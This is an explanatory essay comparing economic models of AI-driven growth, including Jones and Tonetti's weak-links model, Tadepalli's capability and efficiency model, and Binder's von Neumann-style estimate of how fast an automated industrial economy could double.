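Suppose machines eventually do 95 percent of an economy's tasks at almost no cost, but people must always do the rest. If σ is below 1, output depends only on how many people there are and how good they are at the remaining tasks. Automation makes everyone much richer once, but after that, output per person grows only as fast as people improve at what they still do. Jones and Tonetti assume that rate is 0.5 percent a year, so the economy would end up growing more slowly than it does today.

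If machines can do everything, this limit disappears. With the starting values in Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy invests a fifth of its output in machines, loses 5 percent of them to wear each year, and gets 40 cents of output a year from each dollar's worth. Each dollar's worth then adds 8 cents of new machines a year and loses 5 cents, so the stock grows by 3 percent. Today, adding machines without adding workers would soon reduce output per machine. With full automation it would not, and research could keep raising output per machine. If that output doubled, the stock would grow by 11 percent a year, and if it doubled again, by 27 percent. Growth is then explosive in the strict sense, because its rate keeps rising.

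### A model in which output pays for ideas

Jones and Tonetti model the period between today's economy and these two endings. In their model, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

New ideas arrive at the rate

dQ/dt = q R / Q²

where Q is the stock of ideas, R is research spending and q is a constant. The Q² means that ideas get harder to find. Once the stock has doubled, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research spending.

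In Jones and Tonetti's model, when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, machines become 4 to 10 percent more productive at every task, depending on the version of the model, but people become only 0.5 percent more productive. Jones and Tonetti chose a low figure for people partly by introspection. They doubt that a college graduate today, without a computer, is much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than one in 1950.

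The model ranks tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest. As machines improve, firms automate tasks in that order, switching each one when machines can do it more cheaply than people. A fifth of output goes into new machines and a fixed share into research, and people consume the rest. Research uses the same mix of goods and services as everything else, so a weak link that slows the economy slows research equally.

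To set the speed of the loop, Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises literature, to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how automated each was in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

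Each step of automation concentrates the workforce on fewer tasks. If capital's share of income stays stable, a 1 percent fall in the share of tasks that people do raises output per person by 1/(1 − σ) percent, or 1.43 percent at σ = 0.3. Historically, that share has fallen by 1.7 percent a year, which adds about 2.4 percentage points to annual growth (1.7 × 1.43), roughly all the long-run growth in US output per person.

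This step also explains why automating new tasks has mattered so much. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have occurred.

### Two speeds and three endings

Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. In the slow version, AI continues the pattern seen in the private business sector since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as they did in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017, when the gap was 9.5 points. The figures below come from the March 2026 draft. Jones's May slides show somewhat faster growth in both versions.

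In the slow version, growth in income per person starts at 2 percent a year in 2020 and reaches 2.2 percent in 2040, 2.5 percent in 2060 and 2.9 percent in 2080. (These values come from the simulation graphs. The paper's introduction gives 2.5 percent for 2075 rather than 2060.) Income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the fast version, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040, when income is 2.4 times what steady 2 percent growth would have produced.

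Each speed has three possible endings, because past data cannot show whether machines will ever do the last few tasks.

| Human tasks in the long run | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3 percent of tasks | Growth rises for about 75 years, then eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Growth rises much faster, then eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |
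| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth very slowly approaches 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Machines take over every task | Growth explodes, but not until after about 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

The equations stop describing any real economy as income approaches infinity, because energy or materials would run short first. The fast version also assumes 4.2 percent growth in 2020, which did not happen, so its predicted explosion is better dated as a little under 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve as fast as computers.

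At the slow speed, the three endings look the same for the next 75 years. Two people who agree on the pace of automation until 2060 should therefore make almost the same forecast for that year, even if one thinks people will always have to run kindergartens and the other thinks robots will do everything by 2150.

### What decides whether growth explodes

In the middle ending, where the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent. With their values,

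Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57θ)

where θ is the percentage by which 1 percent more ideas improves machines. The ⅓ reflects how hard ideas are to find, since 1 percent more research spending eventually yields only a third of a percent more ideas. The 0.5 is the effect of ideas on people. The 0.57 is capital's share of income divided by labour's, which also counts the further machines that extra output pays for.

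In the slow version, θ is 4.13 and Φ is 0.95. Each round of the loop adds slightly less than the one before, so growth continues only if the population grows. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person eventually grows by Φ/(1 − Φ) = 19 percent a year. In the fast version, θ is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06. Each round adds more than the one before, so growth explodes even with a constant population.

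The long-run prediction is extremely sensitive when Φ is close to 1. At 0.90 the economy would approach 9 percent growth instead of 19, and just above 1 it would explode. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that links Φ to measurable quantities:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x / (1 − σ)) / 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 3 is the initial growth rate of total output. The table lists Φ for other values of x and σ, calculated the same way.

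| Automation rate (x) | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% a year (half the historical estimate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% a year (private business) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% a year (computer industry) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Plausible estimates of σ range from about 0 to 0.6. At the historical automation rate, growth could stay modest forever or eventually explode, depending on where σ falls in that range. At an automation rate of 4 percent a year, growth explodes at any of these values.

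The automation rate is also the least certain number, because it comes from a chatbot's judgement of what machines could do in past decades. If the true rate were half that, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Machines might then have contributed much less to past growth than Jones and Tonetti conclude, and the slow version of their model would have little basis.

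Even at a high Φ of 2.06, the explosion takes nearly 40 years, because each doubling of machine productivity makes it possible to automate only some of the remaining tasks.

### Research that can run ahead of the economy

A model with a separate AI research sector predicts much faster growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes the economy as a network in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive. For example, better software helps chip designers, and better chips help software researchers. In a second feedback loop, higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

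A made-up example shows how these links can make progress accelerate even when no single effect is strong enough alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 percent improvement in software, and chips work the same way. Each field alone would slow down, because the next improvement would be only 0.36 percent, and so on. Now suppose a 1 percent improvement in either field also improves the other by 0.3 percent. If both improve by 1 percent, the next round brings 0.9 percent in each, so progress still fades. If the extra income also pays for enough research to add another 0.2 percent in each field, the next round brings 1.1 percent and progress accelerates.

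Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to recent trends in AI. In it, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time. That is about a sixth of the time in Jones and Tonetti's fast version, which has far more automation outside computing.

The 5 percent figure makes the result striking, but it is unclear how the other sectors could keep up. If people still do 95 percent of the work in those sectors, output can explode only if new ideas make them vastly more productive or if other things can easily replace what they do. Standard growth models allow the first because they assume a new idea raises the productivity of a whole sector, including its workers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas barely raise the productivity of work that people still do. Construction fits this assumption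 better, since half a century of progress in computing did not make builders noticeably more productive. The six-year result is therefore more convincing for software and chips than for buildings.

Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if machines take over tasks fast enough. The two papers agree that bottlenecks limit growth for as long as they remain, and their forecasts differ mainly over how long that will be.

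### Capability and efficiency in AI research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast progress in AI research must be for an intelligence explosion, assuming that the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed. Many earlier models add up research effort, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, some tasks are beyond a weak AI no matter how many copies of it are running.

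The model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and AI can do half of their tasks. If its chips could do unlimited work, the people would all move to the other half, and research would still reach a ceiling of

1,000 × (1 / 0.5)^(1/(1−σ))

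With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 for research, this equals the output of about 5,900 researchers working without AI. Each time AI halves the share of tasks that only people can do, it multiplies the ceiling by 5.9. Weak links therefore do not stop progress as long as AI capability keeps improving, even if some tasks always require people.

Being able to automate every task is not enough either. If the chips could do only as much work as another 1,000 people, the laboratory's output would never exceed that of 2,000 researchers. Output could grow further only if each chip did more work.

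Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. Research accelerates indefinitely only if both numbers are above 1. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 percent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that sample from the uncertainty in every input, progress accelerates indefinitely 49 percent of the time. That is close to the roughly 50 percent chance Forethought gave the software loop in 2025.

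Efficiency is the lower of the two numbers in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress lead to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Tasks that resist automation are therefore not the most likely obstacle to the software loop.

The capability estimate relies on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the software and research tasks that an AI succeeds at half the time. This length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combines the trend with an assumption about how many long tasks research contains. If some short tasks resist AI for reasons other than length, such as a lack of clear feedback, capability will improve more slowly than the estimate implies.

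The model also leaves out the computing power that laboratories need to train models and run experiments. Too little computing power for either could stop the loop even if both conditions hold, so 49 percent may be too high for a loop with no new chips. In practice laboratories keep buying chips, which would raise that figure.

### AI as a new workforce

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. They thought the chances of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even. All three arguments for explosive growth assume that AI can replace human workers across the economy, so investment can increase the workforce as well as the number of machines.

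One argument concerns what happens when everything involved in production can expand. If an economy doubles its machines, buildings and AI workers, it should produce about twice as much even without new ideas. It can also spend twice as much on research, which eventually adds another 0.32 percent to productivity for each 1 percent increase. Growth accelerates if

β + 0.32 > 1

where β is the percentage by which output rises when machines and AI workers increase by 1 percent. Land and other things that nobody can make more of keep β below 1, but they would have to reduce it below 0.68 to stop the acceleration.

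This argument is weaker if the fixed input is a weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu treat β as constant, which implies that machines can keep making up for scarce land. If σ between land and machines is below 1, β falls as machines multiply, and growth eventually slows. The formula is still useful because 0.32 is almost the same as the ⅓ that Jones and Tonetti use. Both figures come from the same study of how quickly ideas get harder to find, so this parameter cannot explain why the forecasts differ.

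Another argument needs no new ideas at all. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the economy can grow by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. From hardware prices in 2023 and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, they put the cost of the computing for one AI worker at about $15,000. An economy that invests 20 percent of its output would then pass the threshold, and many Western countries have invested that much. At $30,000, the price Binder uses for a robot, it would have to invest 32 percent, and at $60,000 more than half. Delays of a few years before investments produce anything reduce growth only slightly in this model.

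The last argument is that rapid automation could cause a temporary surge in growth. If automating most tasks raised output 14-fold over ten years, growth would average 30 percent a year during that decade, even if it stopped afterwards.

Erdil and Besiroglu find that many of the objections lack numbers. People who expect land or energy to stop growth, for example, rarely say how much growth would be possible first. They take regulation more seriously, but think it would have to last and cover most of the world to prevent explosive growth. They give explosive growth even odds because they are unsure about regulation, scarce inputs and the pace of automation.

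An older model by the economist Robin Hanson shows a similar pattern. Machines first do only the jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, and output grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once machines do most jobs, growth rises to about the rate at which computing improves, around 40 percent a year in Hanson's example.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes when machines can do everything, so the disagreement is about whether and when AI will be able to replace workers that broadly.

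### How fast the remaining tasks disappear

McCluskey, who expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, objects to relying on the historical automation rate. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector. On McCluskey's account, AI had by then learned to transfer skills between tasks but was still too small to affect the figures. Earlier machines did one job each, so their history would be a poor guide to software that can learn almost any job.

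In the model, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If machines kept taking over the remaining tasks at the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, that share would take about 170 years to fall to 1 percent. At 4 percent a year, it would take about 75 years. It takes less time in the simulations because the rate rises. To reach 1 percent by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, 20 times the historical rate.

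At σ = 0.3, that change would multiply output per person 67-fold, which is growth of more than 80 percent a year for seven years. So McCluskey could accept Jones and Tonetti's equations, including their low σ, and still expect annual growth above 30 percent. A low σ means the remaining tasks limit output more, but it does not stop growth if those tasks are automated quickly.

The best reply is that earlier technologies also seemed to break with the past. Electricity, engines and computers did not raise growth, and Jones suggests they may only have kept it from slowing down. Driverless cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since DARPA, the US military research agency, held its breakthrough race in 2005.

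McCluskey is right that data from before 2023 cannot rule out a sudden acceleration, but a 20-fold increase in the automation rate needs strong evidence, and most of the rapid progress so far has been in software and other cognitive work. Recent results in robotics make a rise above the historical rate likely, but they do not come close to showing that machines could automate a third of the remaining tasks every year.

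### Whether research goes to the weak links

In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti found that output in 2040 would be only 4 percent higher than without the acceleration. Responding to that draft, Coey objects that the model spreads innovation over all tasks. If researchers concentrated on the last human tasks instead, those tasks could disappear much faster.

Construction is the best evidence against relying on high prices to attract research, since its relative prices rose for half a century and drew little. High prices attract research only if the inventor can sell the result widely, which is hard when the customers are thousands of small builders working under different local rules. AI could change this by making research cheaper.

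*Data-Driven Automation* offers some support for both sides. In its model, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put more capital into the tasks with little data, as Coey expects. But they put in too little, because each firm ignores how the data it generates would help everyone else. The share of tasks that people do falls quickly at first, then ever more slowly. If it were 20 percent after ten years and fell in inverse proportion to time, it would be 10 percent after 20 years and 2 percent after 100.

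Growth still explodes in this model once firms can reinvest in more machines, even if tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Before that, the economy may split into industries with plenty of data, which help one another automate, and industries with little data, which don't automate until useful data reaches them from elsewhere. The second group would probably include construction and care work.

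### Whether AI changes the model or only its numbers

Coey also objects that a model with a single stock of ideas cannot represent AI that improves itself. Such a model counts an advance in AI research the same as an advance in farming, so the software loop cannot accelerate ahead of the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's model does have this gap, which the network model fills. But modelling AI research separately does not guarantee an explosion, and Tadepalli gives nearly even odds. Even if the software loop accelerates, better software still has to spread to the sectors where people do most of the work.

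Coey also doubts that numbers estimated from past research will stay the same once AI does the research. AI might combine earlier work better, or test fewer useless hypotheses. If 1 percent more research spending eventually yielded half a percent more ideas instead of a third of a percent, Φ in the slow version would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would explode in the long run. The main reason to doubt such a change is that ideas kept getting harder to find while researchers adopted computers, databases and the internet, all of which seemed likely to bring similar benefits.

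Coey suggests adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model, as a separate stock of AI labour that grows with investment and can do the same tasks as people. The model's machines can already replace people completely at any task they are able to do, and investment already increases their number, so adding digital workers changes nothing unless they can do tasks that other machines cannot. An AI versatile enough to learn any job would take over many tasks at once, which again means a higher automation rate.

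A similar answer applies to Coey's point that people and machines often do a task together. If a robot finds hidden cables for an electrician, Jones and Tonetti would count finding a cable and connecting it as two tasks, and their model already includes the gain from automating the first. It would not include the gain from a tool that helps the electrician connect the cable faster. If AI provides many such tools, people will get better at their tasks by more than 0.5 percent a year, and growth will be faster even if some tasks are never automated.

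The automation rate therefore explains more of the disagreement than σ or whether AI is classed as capital or labour. But a high rate produces fast growth only if there are enough machines to do the newly automated work. In the 67-fold example, the economy would have to build those machines within seven years, and in Jones and Tonetti's model investment becomes working machines with no construction delay.

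## How fast an automated industrial economy could expand

How quickly an economy can make the machines for newly automated work depends on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the maximum reinvestment growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. Growth at this rate requires no new inventions, because the economy makes more of the same things.

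### An economy of robots and buildings

Suppose an economy makes only robots and buildings, and neither wears out. Making one robot a year takes one robot working full-time and half of a factory building. Putting up one building a year takes four robots, which work outdoors.

If this economy starts with 800 robots and 200 buildings, 400 robots can work in factories and make 400 more, while the other 400 put up 100 buildings. After a year the economy has 1,200 robots and 300 buildings, 50 percent more of each, and it can grow by 50 percent again the next year. No plan can sustain faster growth.

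An economy with the wrong mix starts more slowly. If it has 900 robots but only 100 buildings, its factories have room to make just 200 more robots in the first year. The 700 robots not needed in the factories can put up 175 buildings. The number of robots therefore grows by only 22 percent that year, but the economy then has the right mix and can grow by 50 percent a year.

Growth depends much more on whether the economy can make more builders than on whether each builder becomes more productive. Growth continues at 50 percent a year even if a building always takes four robots, and halving that to two would raise growth only to 62 percent. But if only people can put up buildings and the number of builders stays at 400, they add 100 buildings every year, so growth falls from 50 percent in the first year to 33 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third.

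### The calculation from US data

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies von Neumann's method to the 398 industries in the US input-output tables for 2017. These tables record how much steel, electricity and everything else each industry uses. Other official data show what buildings and machines each industry has and how quickly they wear out. The fastest growth rate, g, satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

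where x is a list of every industry's output. Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out buildings and machines, and gBx is the new buildings and machines they need in order to grow. Nothing is left over for households.

Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, doing the work of about four full-time employees. Each row of the table adds one complication to those above it and shows the resulting doubling time of output.

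| What the calculation adds | Plants run as they do today | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free robots and computing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by households | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Today's economy grows far more slowly than an automated one could because extra factories would have no workers to run them. Binder points out that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most investment only replaces things that wear out.

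The fastest-growing economy would have a very different mix of industries.

| Sector | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

These figures already reflect flat construction productivity. In the calculation, a building takes as much material, equipment and labour as American builders used in 2017, after half a century of stagnation, but robots supply the labour. The stagnation is therefore not a reason to doubt a doubling time of about a year, unless its causes would also keep robots from doing the work.

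Labour productivity can be a misleading guide to how fast an automated economy could grow. When Binder repeated the calculation with older US tables, the maximum growth rate for 1947 was more than twice that for 2017. Since 1947, industry has replaced workers with expensive machinery, which raises output per worker but means each new factory requires more equipment. If robots make labour cheap, some older methods become attractive again.

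### Chips, energy and materials

The cost of robots and computing matters more than Binder sometimes suggests. In Binder's technical tables, a tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with plants running around the clock, though Binder writes that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. The computing estimate could also be wrong by more than a factor of ten, because it assumes that matching a human brain takes about a million billion operations a second, and the plausible range extends roughly a hundredfold in either direction. At the upper end, data centres would become one of the largest sectors in the economy, unless computing became much cheaper first.

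Chip-making equipment could slow expansion because the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that come almost entirely from one company, ASML. One commenter in an online discussion of the calculation argued that making more of this equipment might be the main limit on rapid expansion. Binder replied that chips account for only a small share of the capital the economy needs, but acknowledged not having studied the question in detail. The input-output tables cannot resolve this question because they may group a specialised industry that expands slowly with others that expand easily.

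Oil is the resource most likely to run short. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. There is plenty of coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching entirely to nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years, and switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen it to 1.5 years. The solar estimate is too optimistic because it includes only four hours of storage.

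Metals are a smaller problem. Mining copper and nickel might take two to three times as much equipment per ton after several doublings, but mining is only about 1 percent of output.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the available land and solar energy would let the world economy grow at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, so an economy that doubled every year could reach those limits within a decade. They also tried to estimate from history how often growth runs into new obstacles, and got a 40 percent chance that one would appear before growth sped up tenfold. After looking at land, energy and capital individually, they lowered this to between 10 and 33 percent.

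### Why delays cost more when growth is fast

A construction lag is the time between committing resources to a building or plant and its first output. If a company puts $100 million of materials into a factory two years before it opens, those resources could have grown elsewhere to $104 million in an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, or to $400 million in one that doubles every year. The delay therefore adds 4 percent to the true cost of the factory in the first economy and 300 percent in the second.

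In an economy with one type of capital, the growth rate with a delay of T years is the solution to

g = a e^(−gT)

where a is the growth rate without any delay. A one-year delay reduces growth from 5 percent to 4.8 percent, but from 80 percent to 49 percent. If equipment became ten times cheaper, so that a rose from 80 to 800 percent, growth would rise only to about 160 percent. At that speed, halving the delay would help more than halving the cost of equipment again.

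In Binder's estimates, delays affect the doubling time but are not the main factor. If equipment takes about five weeks to arrive and start work, increasing the average delay for buildings from zero to two years lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years. A two-year average delay corresponds to a four-year construction project, because builders use materials throughout the project, until just before it opens. Most factories take only one to two years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

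Waiting for planning permission before ordering steel ties up little except land. But if officials approved only a fixed number of projects a year, they would limit growth just as a fixed number of builders would.

An appendix by Erdil and Besiroglu uses a smoother kind of delay, in which investment gradually catches up with what people save. If G is the growth rate without delays and T is the average delay in years, growth is

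g = (√(1 + 4GT) − 1) / 2T

| Growth without delays | With an average delay of 1 year | With an average delay of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 24% | 19% |
| 80% | 52% | 38% |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the growth lost to delays small compared with the uncertainty in their other numbers, but it could still determine whether growth counts as explosive. With a three-year delay, an economy would reach the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth only if it could grow 57 percent without the delay.

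No country has come close to these rates. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2 percent a year, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*. The same article says that expanding the capital stock tenfold in ten years, or 26 percent a year, would be far too expensive with today's technology. Better technology for making capital goods could remove that limit. Binder argues that existing methods allow faster growth because robots remove the shortage of workers that China and South Korea still faced.

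### Starting from today's economy

The United States today resembles the example economy with too few buildings. It produces plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools it would need to make robots and factories. Binder modelled the shift to a faster-growing mix of output, using 71 broader industries, and initially held household consumption at its present level.

In this model, machinery and metals output doubles within months because it starts so low. Energy production grows the slowest of the important sectors because it is already large and power stations require a lot of capital. Binder considers energy production the best single measure of the economy's physical size because every industry uses energy.

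Without construction delays, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years if plants run as they do today, or after 2.4 years if they run around the clock. If construction delays average six months, half of output is invested and plants run around the clock, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3 years. Most plausible combinations of these assumptions give a first doubling in roughly four to five years. With a one-year delay and only 30 percent of output invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

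The model assumes that capable robots are available from the start and that investors respond at once, so the real change could take longer. It could also take less time, because firms may already have built many robots and chip plants by the time AI can do every job.

Demand could support at least three doublings of physical output before people ran out of ordinary uses for the goods, although a common objection is that nobody would want so many. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Most of the growth also comes from factories buying machines and building materials, so it does not require households to buy a new car every month. Binder calculates that if the economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the supply of goods to households would double every 20 months.

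How much people would choose to reinvest is harder to predict. In a standard economic model, the preferred growth rate is

g = (r − ρ) / θ

where r is the maximum growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Estimates of θ range from about 1 to 2. If r is 0.59, ρ is 0.05 and θ is 1.5, the economy doubles in a little under two years. Fear of a catastrophe would raise ρ and encourage people to consume more now. An arms race would have the opposite effect.

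### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Physical production could start to speed up before robots can do every job. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought divide what they call an industrial explosion into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots take over the physical work and make more robots. Finally, tiny machines build things much faster than large ones can.

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains to estimate that AI-directed human labour might increase physical output about tenfold without any robots. In their example, workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises them as they work.

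| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold | The best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run firms | 3-fold | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2-fold | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken could switch to physical work |

A tenfold gain is probably too high an estimate. Top firms may have better locations or charge higher prices, neither of which AI could copy. Binder estimates that only about a third of the productivity gap between manufacturing plants comes from things AI could improve, such as management and research. Ten times as much physical output would also require far more materials and machinery, however well AI directed the workers. But even a two- or threefold gain would be large for a stagnant sector such as construction.

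For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, though their appendix also allows for a few years. The world's robot stock most recently took six years to double. Growth would then accelerate as experience made robots cheaper to produce. Based on past cost reductions in other industries, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

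If the number of robots doubles once a year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Mathematically, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so something would have to stop the acceleration.

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a type of capital whose cost falls slowly could hold back the rest of the economy if it has no good substitute. Construction is an obvious candidate, since decades of experience have not made buildings cheaper. In the example with robots and buildings, growth would reach only 71 percent even if making a robot took no robot labour. Poor construction productivity could therefore prevent much of the acceleration in this stage, even if robots did all the building.

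The final stage is much more speculative. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week. Davidson and Hadshar base their own estimate of the upper limit on growth partly on fruit flies, whose population can double in days. Fruit flies show that complex things can reproduce that fast, but not that machines could manufacture everything a modern economy uses at the same speed.

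### If people still have to do the building

Binder estimates that production could grow 20-fold if people still had to do one task in 20. That estimate would be too high if robots learned to do every job except construction, because construction would be a much larger part of a fast-growing economy than it is today.

Suppose construction's 4.7 percent share of output is also its share of workers. If all other workers moved into construction, its output could rise by a factor of about 21 (1/0.047). At the maximum growth rate, however, construction makes up 19.5 percent of output, so each unit of total output requires about 4.1 times as much building work (19.5/4.7). The economy would therefore run out of builders at about 5 times its present size (21/4.1), not 20 times.

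The table repeats this calculation with other assumptions. It uses Binder's shares, which are rough because prices would change greatly during such an expansion.

| Who can build | Construction output | Size of the economy when it runs out of builders |
|---|---|---|
| A third of other workers join today's builders | 8-fold | 1.9 times today's |
| All join, but newcomers do half as much work | 11-fold | 2.7 times today's |
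| All join and work as well as today's builders | 21-fold | 5 times today's |
| All join, and AI direction doubles everyone's output | 43-fold | 10 times today's |

The time needed to train workers could limit expansion more than the number of people available. In Binder's transition model, with a six-month delay and half of output invested, the economy would reach five times its present size after about seven years. The construction workforce would have to grow by about 55 percent a year to keep up. Labourers might learn quickly enough, but electricians need years of training.

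If nobody moved into construction, today's builders could support only about a quarter of the maximum growth rate, or about 15 percent a year using Binder's estimate of delays. Even that would require them to stop building houses and repairing roads, and the rate would fall as the economy grew.

Running out of builders would slow growth but not stop it. If the supply ran out when the economy was five times its present size and growing at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, the existing builders could still add about three times today's output every year. The economy would grow from 5 to 8, 11 and then 14 times its present size, with yearly growth falling from 60 percent to 38 and then 27 percent. Human-only construction would therefore rule out years of ever-faster growth, but could still allow a boom larger than any in history if most people were able and willing to build.

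Investors would also look for ways to use fewer builders. Robots could make wall panels, wiring and pipework in factories and leave only the assembly to people. Moving half the labour off site would double the size the economy could reach before it ran out of builders. Buildings could be simpler too. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* about why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every year, it is about 1,000 times larger after ten years, so there is little reason to build a factory to last fifty years.

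Laws could reserve construction work for humans even after robots could do it. Binder argues that competition between countries would defeat such laws, and history offers some support. Erdil and Besiroglu point to England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government had repealed the restrictions by the 1840s. This example is better evidence about whether technology spreads between countries than about whether local governments will let people use it.

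A person who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but offers very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, since input-output tables contain no information about what voters will allow. But even a small amount of investment could eventually produce an industrial explosion wherever governments allowed it. In a simpler version of Binder's model, investors put 13 percent of GDP a year into a fully automated industrial sector, and total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 percent a year, doubling takes about twelve years.
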